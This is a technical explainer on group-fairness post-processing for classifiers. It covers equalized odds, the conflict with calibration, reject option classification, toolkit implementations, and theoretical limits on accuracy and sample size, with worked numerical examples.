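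Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting a finished model can give decisions as good as training a fair one from the start if the model's score is perfect, meaning that it equals the true probability of a positive label given the person's features and group. They start with any fair classifier that uses all the features and, for each person, give it the features of a random other person with the same perfect score and group. The score already contains everything the features reveal about the label, so this swap doesn't change how decisions relate to labels and groups. The new decisions therefore have the same loss and fairness as the old ones, but depend only on the score and the group.

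For an imperfect score, the loss grows with its distance from the perfect one. To measure the distance, take everyone with a given group and label, and compare the share who score above a given cut-off under each score. The distance d is the largest difference over all groups, labels and cut-offs. If no mistake costs more than 1, the theorem says:

loss of the derived predictor ≤ loss of the best fair predictor + 2√2 × d

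The theorem covers both equal opportunity and equalized odds, but its guarantee is loose. A distance of 0.05 allows up to 0.14 of extra loss per person, or 14 extra mistakes per 100 people if each mistake adds a loss of 1. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues note in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that Woodworth and others later showed that post-processing can be suboptimal under certain assumptions.

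The theory also assumes that the developer knows the exact distribution of scores, labels and groups. Hardt and colleagues consider this assumption harmless with a binary label and balanced groups, because the developer has to estimate only eight numbers from the data. Larger problems require more estimates. Putzel (2022) extended the linear program to more classes and tested the results on new data.

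| Dataset | Records | Accuracy before and after | Disparity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 22,406 | 88%, 83% | 0.11, 0.01 |
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 93%, 82% | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Cannabis | 1,885 | 74%, 61% | 0.07, 0.16 |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 78%, 41% | 0.05, 0.07 |

The correction produced a fairer classifier only on the largest dataset. On the other three, it lowered accuracy by 11 to 37 points and widened the disparity. Putzel concludes that the method needs enough data to estimate the probabilities reliably.

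### Identical statistics from different causes

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity are all "oblivious" criteria, meaning they can be checked using only the scores or decisions, the labels and the groups. Hardt and colleagues show that no such check can establish why a score differs between groups. They construct two scenarios, each with two groups of equal size, where 88% of one group and 12% of the other have positive labels.

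In one situation, a person's group directly influences the label, and another feature, such as a driving record, depends only on the label. The most accurate score adds the driving record to the group, or to a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. A score based on the driving record alone would satisfy equalized odds.

In the other situation, the label depends only on a feature such as wealth, which differs between the groups. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not seem directly discriminatory. To satisfy equalized odds, the decision maker has to adjust the score by group, in effect holding the richer group to a higher standard.

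The numbers are chosen so that the labels, groups, most accurate score and corrected score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for both. Even the features would not distinguish the two situations unless someone knows what they mean or what causes what, because the same table of features is consistent with both.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that their criterion can measure possible unfairness but cannot prove that a classifier is fair or unfair. A gap in true positive rates is a reason to investigate. Their procedure removes the gap without any investigation, so a developer who applies it automatically skips a step that Hardt and colleagues consider essential.

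### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated if, in every group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% have positive labels, and likewise for other scores. Two other fairness conditions are that the average score of people with positive labels is the same in every group, and that the average score of people with negative labels is the same in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positive labels. If a score meets them approximately, one of those two cases must hold approximately.

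Pleiss and colleagues give a short geometric argument. Let μ be a group's share of positive labels. Let FP be the average score of its truly negative people, and let FN be the average amount by which its truly positive people fall short of 1. A calibrated score averages μ over the whole group, and this implies:

FN = (1 − μ)/μ × FP

If half of a group has positive labels, FN equals FP. If a quarter does, FN is three times FP. Two groups with different shares of positive labels can have the same FN and the same FP only if FN and FP are both zero, which means perfect prediction.

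Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no ratings and used it to explain the COMPAS dispute. Here the positive label is a new arrest, and the predictive value is the share of people rated high-risk who are arrested again:

FPR = [share of positive labels / (1 − share of positive labels)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × TPR

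In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If the predictive value and the true positive rate were both 60% in each group, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If a high-risk rating meant twelve months in jail and a low-risk rating meant none, black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts.

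Chouldechova considers three options. A court could keep the predictive value and false positive rates equal and accept unequal false negative rates, but it would then miss about 70% of black reoffenders. It could keep the predictive value equal and accept unequal false positive rates. Or it could let the predictive value differ and use a different cut-off for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do. She thinks the third option may be preferable, at least in some cases. She also warns that all of these calculations could be misleading if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. In 2015, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

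Pleiss and colleagues looked for a compromise that keeps the scores calibrated and equalizes only one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two kinds. In the group with fewer errors, their method replaces the scores of a random share of people with the group's average score, which makes the scores less informative. If the error is 30% in this group and 40% in the other, and would be 70% if everyone in this group received the average, the share that equalizes the errors is (40 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 25%.

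Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative does better, and called the result "fundamentally unsatisfactory" because people chosen at random would lose accurate predictions. On Adult, equalizing the false negative rates of men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. On 906 heart patients, the method changed little because the weighted errors of the two age groups were already similar. On COMPAS, the method could not match the false positive rates, because even giving every white defendant the group average would not have raised their rate enough. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

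Later work narrows the conflict but does not remove it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibrated scores and equal error rates for decisions at one known cut-off, and shows that the best predictor meeting both requirements can again be derived from the perfect score and the group. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) starts from the randomized post-processing of Hardt and colleagues but drops the assumption that people's behaviour is fixed. It argues that a decision maker can then also equalize the predictive value by changing the consequences of each classification.

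### Knowing the group at the moment of decision

To apply group thresholds, the decision maker must know each person's group, but this information may be unavailable or illegal to use, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing*. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) says that this requirement greatly limits the method's practical use. Fairlearn's guide says that separate rules for each group might also count as disparate treatment in the United States or direct discrimination in the European Union.

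Some newer post-processing methods do not need to know a person's group when making a decision. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) uses a model to estimate a person's group and label jointly from the other features, then adjusts decisions based on those estimates. In its experiments, in-processing methods could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases they could not reduce the gaps between groups as much, probably because their training problem is harder to solve. The post-processing method worked better when the estimates were calibrated.

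### The toolkit versions

The toolkits implement different procedures under the same citation. Fairlearn's works with scores and can enforce either equality of opportunity or equalized odds. By default it aims for an exact match between groups. Since version 0.13, developers can allow a tolerance for equality of opportunity, which reduces the need for random decisions, but not for equalized odds. The error_parity package offers a tolerance for equalized odds and lets developers set how heavily each kind of error counts.

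AIF360's version enforces only equalized odds and uses only yes-or-no decisions. It solves the linear program in four probabilities and then reverses randomly chosen decisions, as does *Equalized Odds Debiasing* in the R package mlr3fairness. The developer cannot choose how to weight the errors. The AIF360 code minimises the sum of each group's false positive rate minus its true positive rate, so a small group counts as much as a large one. It also rounds down the number of decisions to reverse, so a lender who submitted applicants one at a time would see no reversals unless the probability of reversal was 1.

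An early release of the AIF360 code contains what appears to be a mistake in the constraints. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members who are true positives divided by the share who have positive labels, but the code divides by the group's share of all records. For the ten applicants, half of whom are women, this equalizes the number of correctly accepted men and women rather than the rates. The program would then keep only one of the three accepted men, giving true positive rates of 25% for men and 50% for women, which reverses the original 25-point gap.

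When Bellamy and colleagues tested the toolkit on Adult, with race as the protected attribute and 25 random splits of the data, equalized odds post-processing did not significantly change accuracy or fairness. If they used the same code, the faulty constraint may partly explain this.

AIF360 also includes the calibrated method of Pleiss and colleagues, which lets the developer equalize the false positive rate, the false negative rate or, by default, a weighted combination of the two. The method did no better in the same test. Defrance and colleagues list it as having no fairness guarantee and note that it works by reducing performance for one group.

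## Reject option classification

Reject option classification changes a trained model's decisions only in a band around the cut-off, where it gives the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome and the advantaged group the unfavourable one. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang introduced the method in 2012 in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification*. Like the method of Hardt and colleagues, it in effect sets a separate cut-off for each group, but it aims at demographic parity and places the two cut-offs at equal distances from one half. In the 2012 paper's experiments, it kept more accuracy than earlier methods for the same gap between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes, but closing that gap completely required a band that covered most of the range of scores.

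### Bias at the borderline

The method depends on the hypothesis that prejudice changes decisions only in borderline cases. An employer who mildly prefers men will still hire an outstanding woman and reject a very weak male candidate. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) model this in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, the journal version of the 2012 paper. In their model, a decision maker scores each applicant on merit alone, then adds a fixed amount for the advantaged group and subtracts the same amount for the disadvantaged group. If the pass mark is 50 and the bias is 10 points, the bias changes the outcome only for men whose merit is between 40 and 50 and women whose merit is between 50 and 60.

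Nobody records the merit score or the bias, so Kamiran and colleagues use rough stand-ins: the score of a classifier trained without the protected attribute for the biased score, and a setting η (eta) for the bias. A rejected woman with a score above 0.5 − η may have suffered discrimination, and an accepted man with a score below 0.5 + η may have benefited from it. With η = 0.2, the limits are 30 and 70 out of 100, and only two of the ten applicants meet either condition. F2, a rejected woman with a score of 40, is 10 points above her limit. M4, an accepted man with a score of 69, is one point below his. An auditor could use these distances to rank suspicious decisions in old records without changing any of them.

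### The rule and its cut-offs

Let p be the model's estimate of the probability of a positive label. A setting θ (theta), which equals 0.5 + η, fixes the width of the band:

max(p, 1 − p) < θ

Equivalently, p lies between 1 − θ and θ. Disadvantaged people get the favourable outcome inside or above this band, so their cut-off is 1 − θ. Advantaged people get it only above the band, so their cut-off is θ. The table shows the results for the ten applicants at four values of θ.

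| θ | Cut-offs, women and men | Accepted, women and men | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Decisions that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 50 | 2, 4 | 40 points | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 35, 65 | 3, 4 | 20 points | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 30, 70 | 3, 3 | 0 | −25 points | 8 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 10, 90 | 3, 2 | −20 points | −50 points | 7 of 10 |

At θ = 0.7, F2 gets a job and M4 loses his, the same change that reweighing and massaging make. This closes the demographic parity gap but creates a 25-point equal opportunity gap against men, because the employer now accepts both women with positive labels and only three of the four men with positive labels.

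The rule can overshoot equality. With θ = 0.9, the gap is 20 points in favour of women. *Post-processing Algorithms* has a similar example with citizens and noncitizens, where θ = 0.7 turns a 75-point gap into an 8-point gap the other way. The developer therefore has to choose θ, usually by trying several values on validation data.

### Errors with unequal costs

Kamiran and colleagues also describe the rule as a change in the cost of mistakes. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a disadvantaged person costs c and wrongly accepting one costs 1. Rejecting then has an expected cost of c × p and accepting has an expected cost of 1 − p, so accepting is cheaper when p exceeds 1/(1 + c). This cut-off equals 1 − θ when:

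c = θ / (1 − θ)

For the advantaged group, the costs are reversed, so a wrongful acceptance counts c times as much as a wrongful rejection, and the cut-off is θ. The ratio c is 1.5 at θ = 0.6, 2.3 at θ = 0.7 and 9 at θ = 0.9. A developer can use this ratio to judge whether a band is reasonable. An employer who uses θ = 0.9 treats the wrongful rejection of one woman as equal to the wrongful hiring of nine women.

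Reversing a decision reduces accuracy least when the score is near the middle of the scale. If the scores were exact probabilities, reversing a decision about someone with probability p would add |2p − 1| expected mistakes. That is 0.2 for F2 and 0.38 for M4, but 0.96 for F1, whose score is 2. Kamiran and colleagues conclude that, for any θ, the expected loss of accuracy is the smallest possible.

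This is true if the aim is to change a given number of decisions, but the aim is to narrow a gap, so group sizes matter. Women are a third of the Adult records that Kamiran and colleagues used, so accepting one more woman narrows the gap twice as much as rejecting one more man. Closing the gap with the least expected loss of accuracy would require moving the women's cut-off twice as far from one half as the men's, but a single θ moves both by the same distance.

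### Abstention without a referee

The name comes from an older technique in which a classifier with a "reject option" withholds its decision on uncertain cases and refers them elsewhere, often to a person. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. If the loss from referring a case is 1 − θ times the loss from a mistake, referring gives the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a mistake is higher than 1 − θ. This is the band defined above.

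Reject option classification uses the same band, but nobody reviews the cases in it. The method discards the model's label for each of these cases and assigns a new one according to the person's group. "Reject" refers to discarding the label, so F2 counts as a "rejected" case even though F2 gets the job.

Schreuder and Chzhen's own method does abstain. The developer fixes the share of each group that the classifier must decide, and the method finds the most accurate rule that gives the groups equal selection rates among the decided cases. The best rule again leaves a band of scores undecided, but the position and width of the band can differ between groups. Schreuder and Chzhen report that a moderate rate of abstention lets the classifier meet demographic parity without the usual loss of accuracy.

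That result depends on the undecided cases being handled accurately and fairly, a condition Schreuder and Chzhen warn practitioners not to overlook. Work by Jones and others, cited in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), shows that ordinary abstention can raise overall accuracy and still harm some groups. Reject option classification avoids the expense of human reviewers, but it also gives up what a reviewer could do, such as request another document or a medical test.

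### The experiments of 2012 and 2018

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang tested the method in 2012 on 16,281 Adult records and on the 1,994 communities in Communities and Crime, with ten-fold cross-validation. As they raised θ from 0.5 to 0.95, the demographic parity gap shrank, and it was close to zero at about θ = 0.9. At the same gap, their method was more accurate than earlier methods.

A θ of 0.9 fits the borderline hypothesis badly, because the band then runs from 10% to 90%. The rule accepts a woman with a score of 11% and rejects a man with a score of 89%. Either the bias in these datasets extended far beyond borderline cases, or much of the gap had some other cause.

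The 2018 paper added Dutch census data and compared the best accuracy that each family of methods achieved with a gap of 5 points.

| Dataset | Reject option methods | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Adult | 84.8% | 84.5% |

The advantage is large on the smallest dataset and slight on the other two. Some of the earlier methods, such as massaging, were designed to make decisions without the protected attribute, so they had less information. The comparison also takes the best of several base classifiers. Kamiran and colleagues consider the choice of classifier a strength, since a developer can pick whichever one suits the data.

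### Ensembles, look-alikes and explanations

The 2012 paper also describes a version for ensembles, which are sets of classifiers that vote. If the classifiers agree about a person, their decision stands. If they disagree, the rule assigns the outcome according to the person's group. This works with classifiers that give no probabilities. The developer narrows the gap by adding classifiers or choosing more varied ones. On Communities and Crime, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour classifier disagreed about 37% of the communities, and relabelling those removed the gap.

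The 2018 paper added "situational rejection", which is based on a procedure that courts accept as evidence of discrimination, where two applicants with similar qualifications but from different groups apply for the same thing. The method compares each person in the band with the most similar people in the other group. For example, a woman in the band gets the decision that most of her nearest male neighbours received. This changes fewer decisions than the plain rule, so it may need a wider band to reach the same gap. It performed about as well as the plain rule, and Kamiran and colleagues recommend it where an organisation may have to justify its decisions in court.

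They also set out to remove only the part of a gap that has no acceptable explanation. Take a feature E that could justify a difference, such as job type, and let r be the average of the two groups' selection rates for one value of that feature. The explained part of the gap is a sum over all the values:

explained gap = Σ [P(E = i | A = a) − P(E = i | A = d)] × rᵢ

Kamiran and colleagues call the part of the gap in acceptance rates that legitimate factors don't explain "illegal discrimination". Among the ten applicants, 60% of the men and 20% of the women applied for board jobs, where the employer accepted everyone. For healthcare jobs, the figures were 40% and 20%, and the average acceptance rate was 75%. Education jobs add nothing to the explained gap because the employer accepted nobody. The explained gap is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 55 points, which is more than the actual gap of 40.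 If job type is a good reason for the difference, the unexplained part is 15 points in favour of women, and setting θ to 0.7 makes it larger.

Kamiran and colleagues found that their methods cut the unexplained gap to almost zero on Adult for every feature they considered a reasonable explanation, and very close to zero on the Dutch data. They needed only one model, whereas the earlier approach trained a separate model for each explanatory feature. On the Dutch data, the earlier approach was slightly more accurate but left a gap of about 10 points. Someone still has to decide which features count as explanations. The "relationship" column in Adult, for example, nearly duplicates sex, so it cannot justify a difference between the sexes.

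### The toolkit versions

The older AIF360 version searches for θ rather than taking it as an input. It tries 100 cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.99 and, for each one, 50 band widths from zero up to the widest band that fits on the scale. It keeps the combinations whose fairness measure is within 0.05 of zero on labelled validation data and picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which weights the two labels equally.

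This differs from the 2012 method in three ways. The band can be centred anywhere, so the search can choose any pair of cut-offs in which the disadvantaged group's is lower. The search can target the equal opportunity gap or the average odds difference instead of demographic parity. It also maximises balanced accuracy, which may considerably reduce ordinary accuracy on data like Adult, where few people have positive labels.

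The code's fallback appears to contain a mistake. If no combination meets the limit, the code issues a warning and chooses the combination with the lowest value of the fairness measure. AIF360 subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so the lowest value corresponds to the largest gap against the disadvantaged group. This should rarely matter, because a cut-off that rejects almost everyone usually meets the limit.

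The newer, scikit-learn-compatible AIF360 version uses a cut-off of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 by default, which is the 2012 rule with θ = 0.6. Searching for the best values requires a separate class. Two studies that report results for "AIF360's reject option classification" may therefore have tested quite different methods.

A fixed band can easily miss its target. Bantilan (2018), in *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a tutorial for another toolkit, applied the method to German Credit with default settings. A gap of 9.2 points in favour of men became a gap of 4.0 points in favour of women, and balanced accuracy fell from 61.9% to 55.4%. These figures may come from faulty code, because the tutorial gives the same accuracy to six decimal places whether it corrects for sex or for foreign-worker status, although the two corrections should change decisions about different people.

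### Doubts about the band

The borderline hypothesis is an assumption, and the classifier's score is a poor test of it. A score is near one half when similar people in the training data received mixed decisions. If an employer turns away every woman in some line of work, the records contain no mixed decisions, and the classifier learns to reject such women with high confidence. F1 and F4 could be in this position. Their scores are 2, so the method treats their rejections as the safest in the table. The hypothesis is still common, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes unfairness as more likely near the boundary.

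Kamiran and colleagues trained a classifier on the Dutch census of 1971, when the gap between men and women in economic status was 58.66 points, and tested it on the census of 2001, when the gap was 24 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures). As θ increased, accuracy rose until the gap in the predictions had narrowed to about 20 points, and then fell. The correction therefore moved decisions towards those of a more equal period. This result is weaker evidence that the bias of 1971 was concentrated near the cut-off, since another method that narrowed the gap might have improved accuracy in the same way.

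Who falls in the band also depends on how the classifier scales its scores. Naive Bayes treats related features as separate evidence, which tends to push its scores towards 0 and 100. A more cautious model could rank the ten applicants in the same order but give M2 a score of 68 instead of 89, and he would then also lose the job at θ = 0.7. Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs avoid this problem because they depend on the order of the scores and the error rates at each point. Kamiran and colleagues concede that a classifier's boundary can be quite arbitrary where there are few examples, so distance from it is an uncertain guide to risk. They suggest more human oversight in such cases, which was the purpose of the original reject option.

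The third objection is that the method openly uses the protected attribute when making decisions. Faisal Kamiran and Calders had earlier argued that this was contradictory and legally risky, but the 2018 paper argues that if the only available data is biased, effective control is possible only when the decision maker knows each person's group. It adds that organisations need the same information for lawsuits and affirmative action. These arguments address the practical objection more than the legal one.

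### Several attributes and the choice of group

Because the method does not change the model, a developer can correct for another attribute without retraining. Kamiran and colleagues did this on the Adult dataset with sex, race and education, and the gap for each attribute fell towards zero as θ rose. Massaging requires retraining for each attribute.

*The more the merrier* instead merges two attributes into one before applying the method. Under its OR rule, a person counts as disadvantaged if either attribute applies, under AND only if both do, and under XOR only if exactly one does. In simulated data, OR barely reduced the accuracy of reject option classification, while XOR reduced it by about 12% and AND by nearly 25%. In the same study, reject option classification alone had an accuracy of 0.82 and reweighing alone 0.61, but together they reached only 0.49, probably because they correct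 the same gap twice. With the ten applicants' figures, reweighing followed by a band of θ = 0.7 would lower the women's cut-off to 16% and raise the men's to 86%.

The user must also specify which group is disadvantaged, and a wrong choice reverses the method's effect. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the method with θ = 0.6 on the records of 42,138 students at a public college in Ontario, using a model that predicts which new students will complete their programmes. Their code labelled the smallest group as disadvantaged. For residency, that was international students, although the model predicted success for 91.6% of them and only 75.6% of domestic students. The method widened this gap from 16 to 21 points. When they labelled domestic students as disadvantaged instead, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points.

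With three gender categories, the same code favoured the 42 students whose gender was unknown or non-binary and treated both men and women as advantaged. The share predicted to succeed fell from 87.8% to 84.5% among women and from 77.0% to 72.4% among men, so the gap between men and women grew slightly.

Even the corrected version had a drawback that the demographic parity gap does not measure. The college's advisers contact students who are predicted to fail, so those predicted to succeed are not offered help. Among domestic students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%.

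## What theory predicts

Reweighing, equality of opportunity and reject option classification can all lead to a rule with a different cut-off for each group. If a developer wants to limit a single gap between groups and knows each person's true chance of a positive label, no classifier that meets the limit is more accurate than a well-chosen pair of group cut-offs. Developers can produce that pair by changing the data, the training or the predictions. In practice, developers have only estimates of those chances, and correcting a badly estimated model can be much worse than training a fair one. If the labels are prejudiced, a fairness constraint can make decisions more accurate.

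### The price of closing a gap

Kamiran and Calders began with a perfect classifier, which matches every label, and asked how much accuracy it must lose to narrow the demographic parity gap. Only two kinds of mistake narrow the gap: accepting a disadvantaged person with a negative label, and rejecting an advantaged person with a positive label. One such mistake moves the selection rate by one point in a group of 100 people and by two points in a group of 50. The cheapest approach is therefore to make all the mistakes in the smaller group:

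smallest loss of accuracy = smaller group's share of people × reduction in the gap

A bank with a fixed number of loans cannot do this, because each extra acceptance in one group requires a rejection in the other. The mistakes then come in pairs:

smallest loss of accuracy = 2 × one group's share × other group's share × reduction in the gap

For the ten applicants, the second formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or two mistakes in ten. Hiring F2 instead of M4 closes the gap with exactly two mistakes. In the Adult data, about a third of the people are women and the gap in the labels is 19.45 points. Closing it would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by about 6.5 points, or by 8.6 points if the number of positive decisions must stay the same.

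An imperfect classifier loses less accuracy per point, because some of the reversed decisions were wrong. If 85% of its decisions are right, reversing one at random loses 0.85 correct decisions on average and gains 0.15. The net loss of 0.7 is the factor (2 × accuracy − 1) in the formula for random flips.

Using scores to choose which decisions to reverse means the first steps lose even less accuracy, because reversing a borderline decision does little harm to accuracy. The loss per reversal grows as the borderline cases run out. On Adult, preferential sampling lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 1.75 points, while random reversals would have lowered it by at least 3.2 points for the same reduction in the gap.

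### The best rule for a single gap

Kamiran and Calders measured this curve on real data but did not analyze it mathematically. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the curve and the rule that produces it. "Bayes-optimal" means as accurate as any classifier can be. A gap is linear if accepting a person changes it by an amount that does not depend on decisions about other people. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps are both linear.

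The problem is then one of budgeting. The developer wants as many correct decisions as possible while keeping a sum below a limit. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, solves problems of this form. The best rule accepts a person if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds a price, t, multiplied by the amount that the acceptance adds to the gap. For demographic parity, this gives:

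cut-off for the disadvantaged group = 1/2 − t / (2 × disadvantaged group's share of people)

cut-off for the advantaged group = 1/2 + t / (2 × advantaged group's share of people)

If a third of the people are women and t is 0.1, the women's cut-off is 0.35 and the men's is 0.575. Reversing the decision about a woman at her cut-off adds 0.3 expected mistakes, twice as many as for a man at his. It also narrows the gap twice as much, so at these cut-offs, narrowing the gap by one more point lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points, whichever group's decisions are reversed. As t increases, the gap narrows and each further point of narrowing lowers accuracy more.

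Equal opportunity has cut-offs of the same kind. Let P be the share of all people who belong to the group and have a positive label:

cut-off for the disadvantaged group = P / (2P + t)

cut-off for the advantaged group = P / (2P − t)

The cut-off therefore moves further in a group with few positive labels.

For the ten applicants, the formulas for demographic parity put the two best cut-offs at equal distances from one half, because the groups are equally large. The reject option method with θ = 0.7 has cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.70, which fit the formula with t = 0.2. Reweighing has cut-offs of 0.31 and 0.73, which deviate slightly from it. On Adult, reweighing's cut-offs are about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men if the model uses sex and estimates the probabilities correctly.

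| Distance the women's cut-off moves, divided by the distance the men's moves | Ten applicants | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for demographic parity | 1 | 2 |
| Reweighing | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| Reject option method | 1 | 1 |

Reweighing comes closer to the best ratio on Adult because its weights depend on the groups' sizes and positive rates. But those weights fix the cut-offs in advance, so the developer cannot choose how much of the gap to close, which the reject option method allows through θ.

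### Three ways to reach it

Zeng and colleagues proved that a developer can reach the best rule at any of the three stages. If the women's cut-off should be 0.3, the developer can resample the training data, multiplying the number of women with positive labels by 0.7 and the number with negative labels by 0.3, up to a common factor. This makes women's odds of a positive label 2.33 times as large, compared with 2.25 times under the original reweighing. The developer can instead keep the data unchanged and set the training penalty to 0.7 for wrongly rejecting a woman and 0.3 for wrongly accepting one, or train an ordinary model and apply the cut-off of 0.3 to women's scores. In each case, the developer adjusts t until the gap reaches the chosen limit.

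Zeng and colleagues tested all three versions on simulated data for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. They trained logistic regressions on 10,000 records. The best possible accuracy was 75.7% when the equal opportunity gap was limited to 30 points, 75.3% at 20 points, 74.5% at 10 and 73.1% at zero, so each 10-point reduction in the limit lowered accuracy by more than the one before. All three versions came within about 0.1 points of these figures.

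The prejudice remover penalises mutual information, which is not a linear gap, and its training is not guaranteed to reach the best pair of cut-offs. The theorem still implies that neither it nor adversarial debiasing can produce a classifier more accurate than the best pair of cut-offs with the same demographic parity gap.

### Deciding without the protected attribute

To use the best pair of cut-offs, the decision maker must know each person's group. Kamiran and Calders treat rules based on such cut-offs as a limit that other methods can approach but not beat, because a model without the group attribute has less information.

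Zeng and colleagues also derived the best rule for this situation. The cut-off now varies from person to person, depending on how strongly the other features suggest each group. For demographic parity it is:

cut-off = 1/2 + (t/2) × [P(advantaged | features) / advantaged share − P(disadvantaged | features) / disadvantaged share]

With equally large groups and t = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.3 for someone whose features identify her as a woman with certainty, 0.34 if they suggest a woman with 90% probability, and 0.5 if they reveal nothing about gender. The method therefore benefits men whose features resemble a typical woman's and disadvantages women whose features resemble a typical man's, as in Lipton and colleagues' example of graduate admissions.

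### Correcting a poor model

Theory predicts that the equality of opportunity method will give near-optimal results if the model's score is close to the true probability. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases where correcting a finished model fails completely.

Suppose half of people have positive labels, the protected attribute matches the label 95% of the time, and another feature matches the label 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses only the protected attribute, accepting everyone in one group and rejecting everyone in the other. A correction step that uses only these decisions and group membership cannot distinguish between members of the same group. To satisfy equalized odds, it must treat everyone alike, which makes it wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the other feature would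 satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

Applying cut-offs to a good score avoids this failure. In one group, the true probability of a positive label is 99% or 68%, depending on the other feature. In the other group, it is 32% or less than 1%. A cut-off of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second gives the same decisions as the better classifier. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which starts from a score. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) likewise treats results about correcting scores and results about correcting decisions as complementary. AIF360's equalized odds method uses only decisions, so it can fail this way.

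Even a score does not help if the model has discarded the useful feature. In a second example, the developer limits a linear model to very few features, and it keeps only the protected attribute. The correction again has to give everyone the same score, which results in an average squared error of 0.25. A fair model of the same kind could have achieved 0.09 or less.

Woodworth and colleagues recommend imposing approximate equalized odds during training and then correcting the result with fresh data. The correction adds few mistakes if training has left only small gaps in error rates between groups. If the larger of the two gaps is 2 percentage points, closing both adds at most two mistakes per 100 people.

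However, training under the exact condition is difficult. They proved that, if a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a nearly optimal linear classifier that even roughly satisfies equalized odds. They proposed a weaker condition that constrains only the correlations between score, group and label. For linear models judged by squared error, correcting a trained model to meet this condition works as well as training a model to meet it from the start.

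### Too little data

A classifier that has no gap in the training data will usually have one in the population. Woodworth and colleagues calculated how many records guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a simple test can distinguish a classifier with no equalized odds gap from one with a gap of α:

records needed = 103 / (α² × share of the rarest combination of group and label)

High-earning women are about 3.7% of the Adult data. The formula gives roughly 280,000 records as the sample needed to detect a gap of 10 points, which is almost six times the size of the dataset. This is a worst-case guarantee, and smaller samples will often be enough. But halving the gap always quadruples the number of records required, and collecting more records of common groups helps little.

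When a fairness constraint is applied only during training, the gap between groups that can remain in the population grows with the model's complexity. Correcting the model's decisions on fresh data removes this dependence, because the correction requires estimating only four probabilities.

Zeng and colleagues' methods have errors of this kind. With a target demographic parity gap of zero on Adult, the average gap on test data was between 0.6 and 1.7 points. On COMPAS, which is much smaller, the resampling and training versions left gaps of 3.0 and 3.4 points.

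### When the labels are wrong

All the losses so far are measured against the recorded labels. But the records may misrepresent the disadvantaged group by omitting some of its positive members or labeling them negative. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked which constraints would lead a learner trained on such records to the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels.

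Suppose the ideal classifier would accept nine women, six with positive labels and three with negative ones. If two thirds of the positive women are missing from the records, two positives and three negatives remain, and an ordinary learner will reject all such women. Equal opportunity prevents this because a classifier that rejects every positive woman must also reject every positive man, which adds errors because the men's records are accurate. With these error rates, the ideal classifier makes the fewest errors on the records of any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, as long as women are less than three quarters of the population.

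The ideal classifier satisfies the equal opportunity constraint even on the biased records. Positive women are missing from the records at random, regardless of their features, so the classifier's true positive rate among those who remain is unchanged. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the ideal classifier is wrong less than 25% of the time, equal opportunity recovers that classifier however strong the two biases are.

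| Does the learner recover the ideal classifier? | Positives missing | Positives labelled negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Extra weight on the disadvantaged group's positives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

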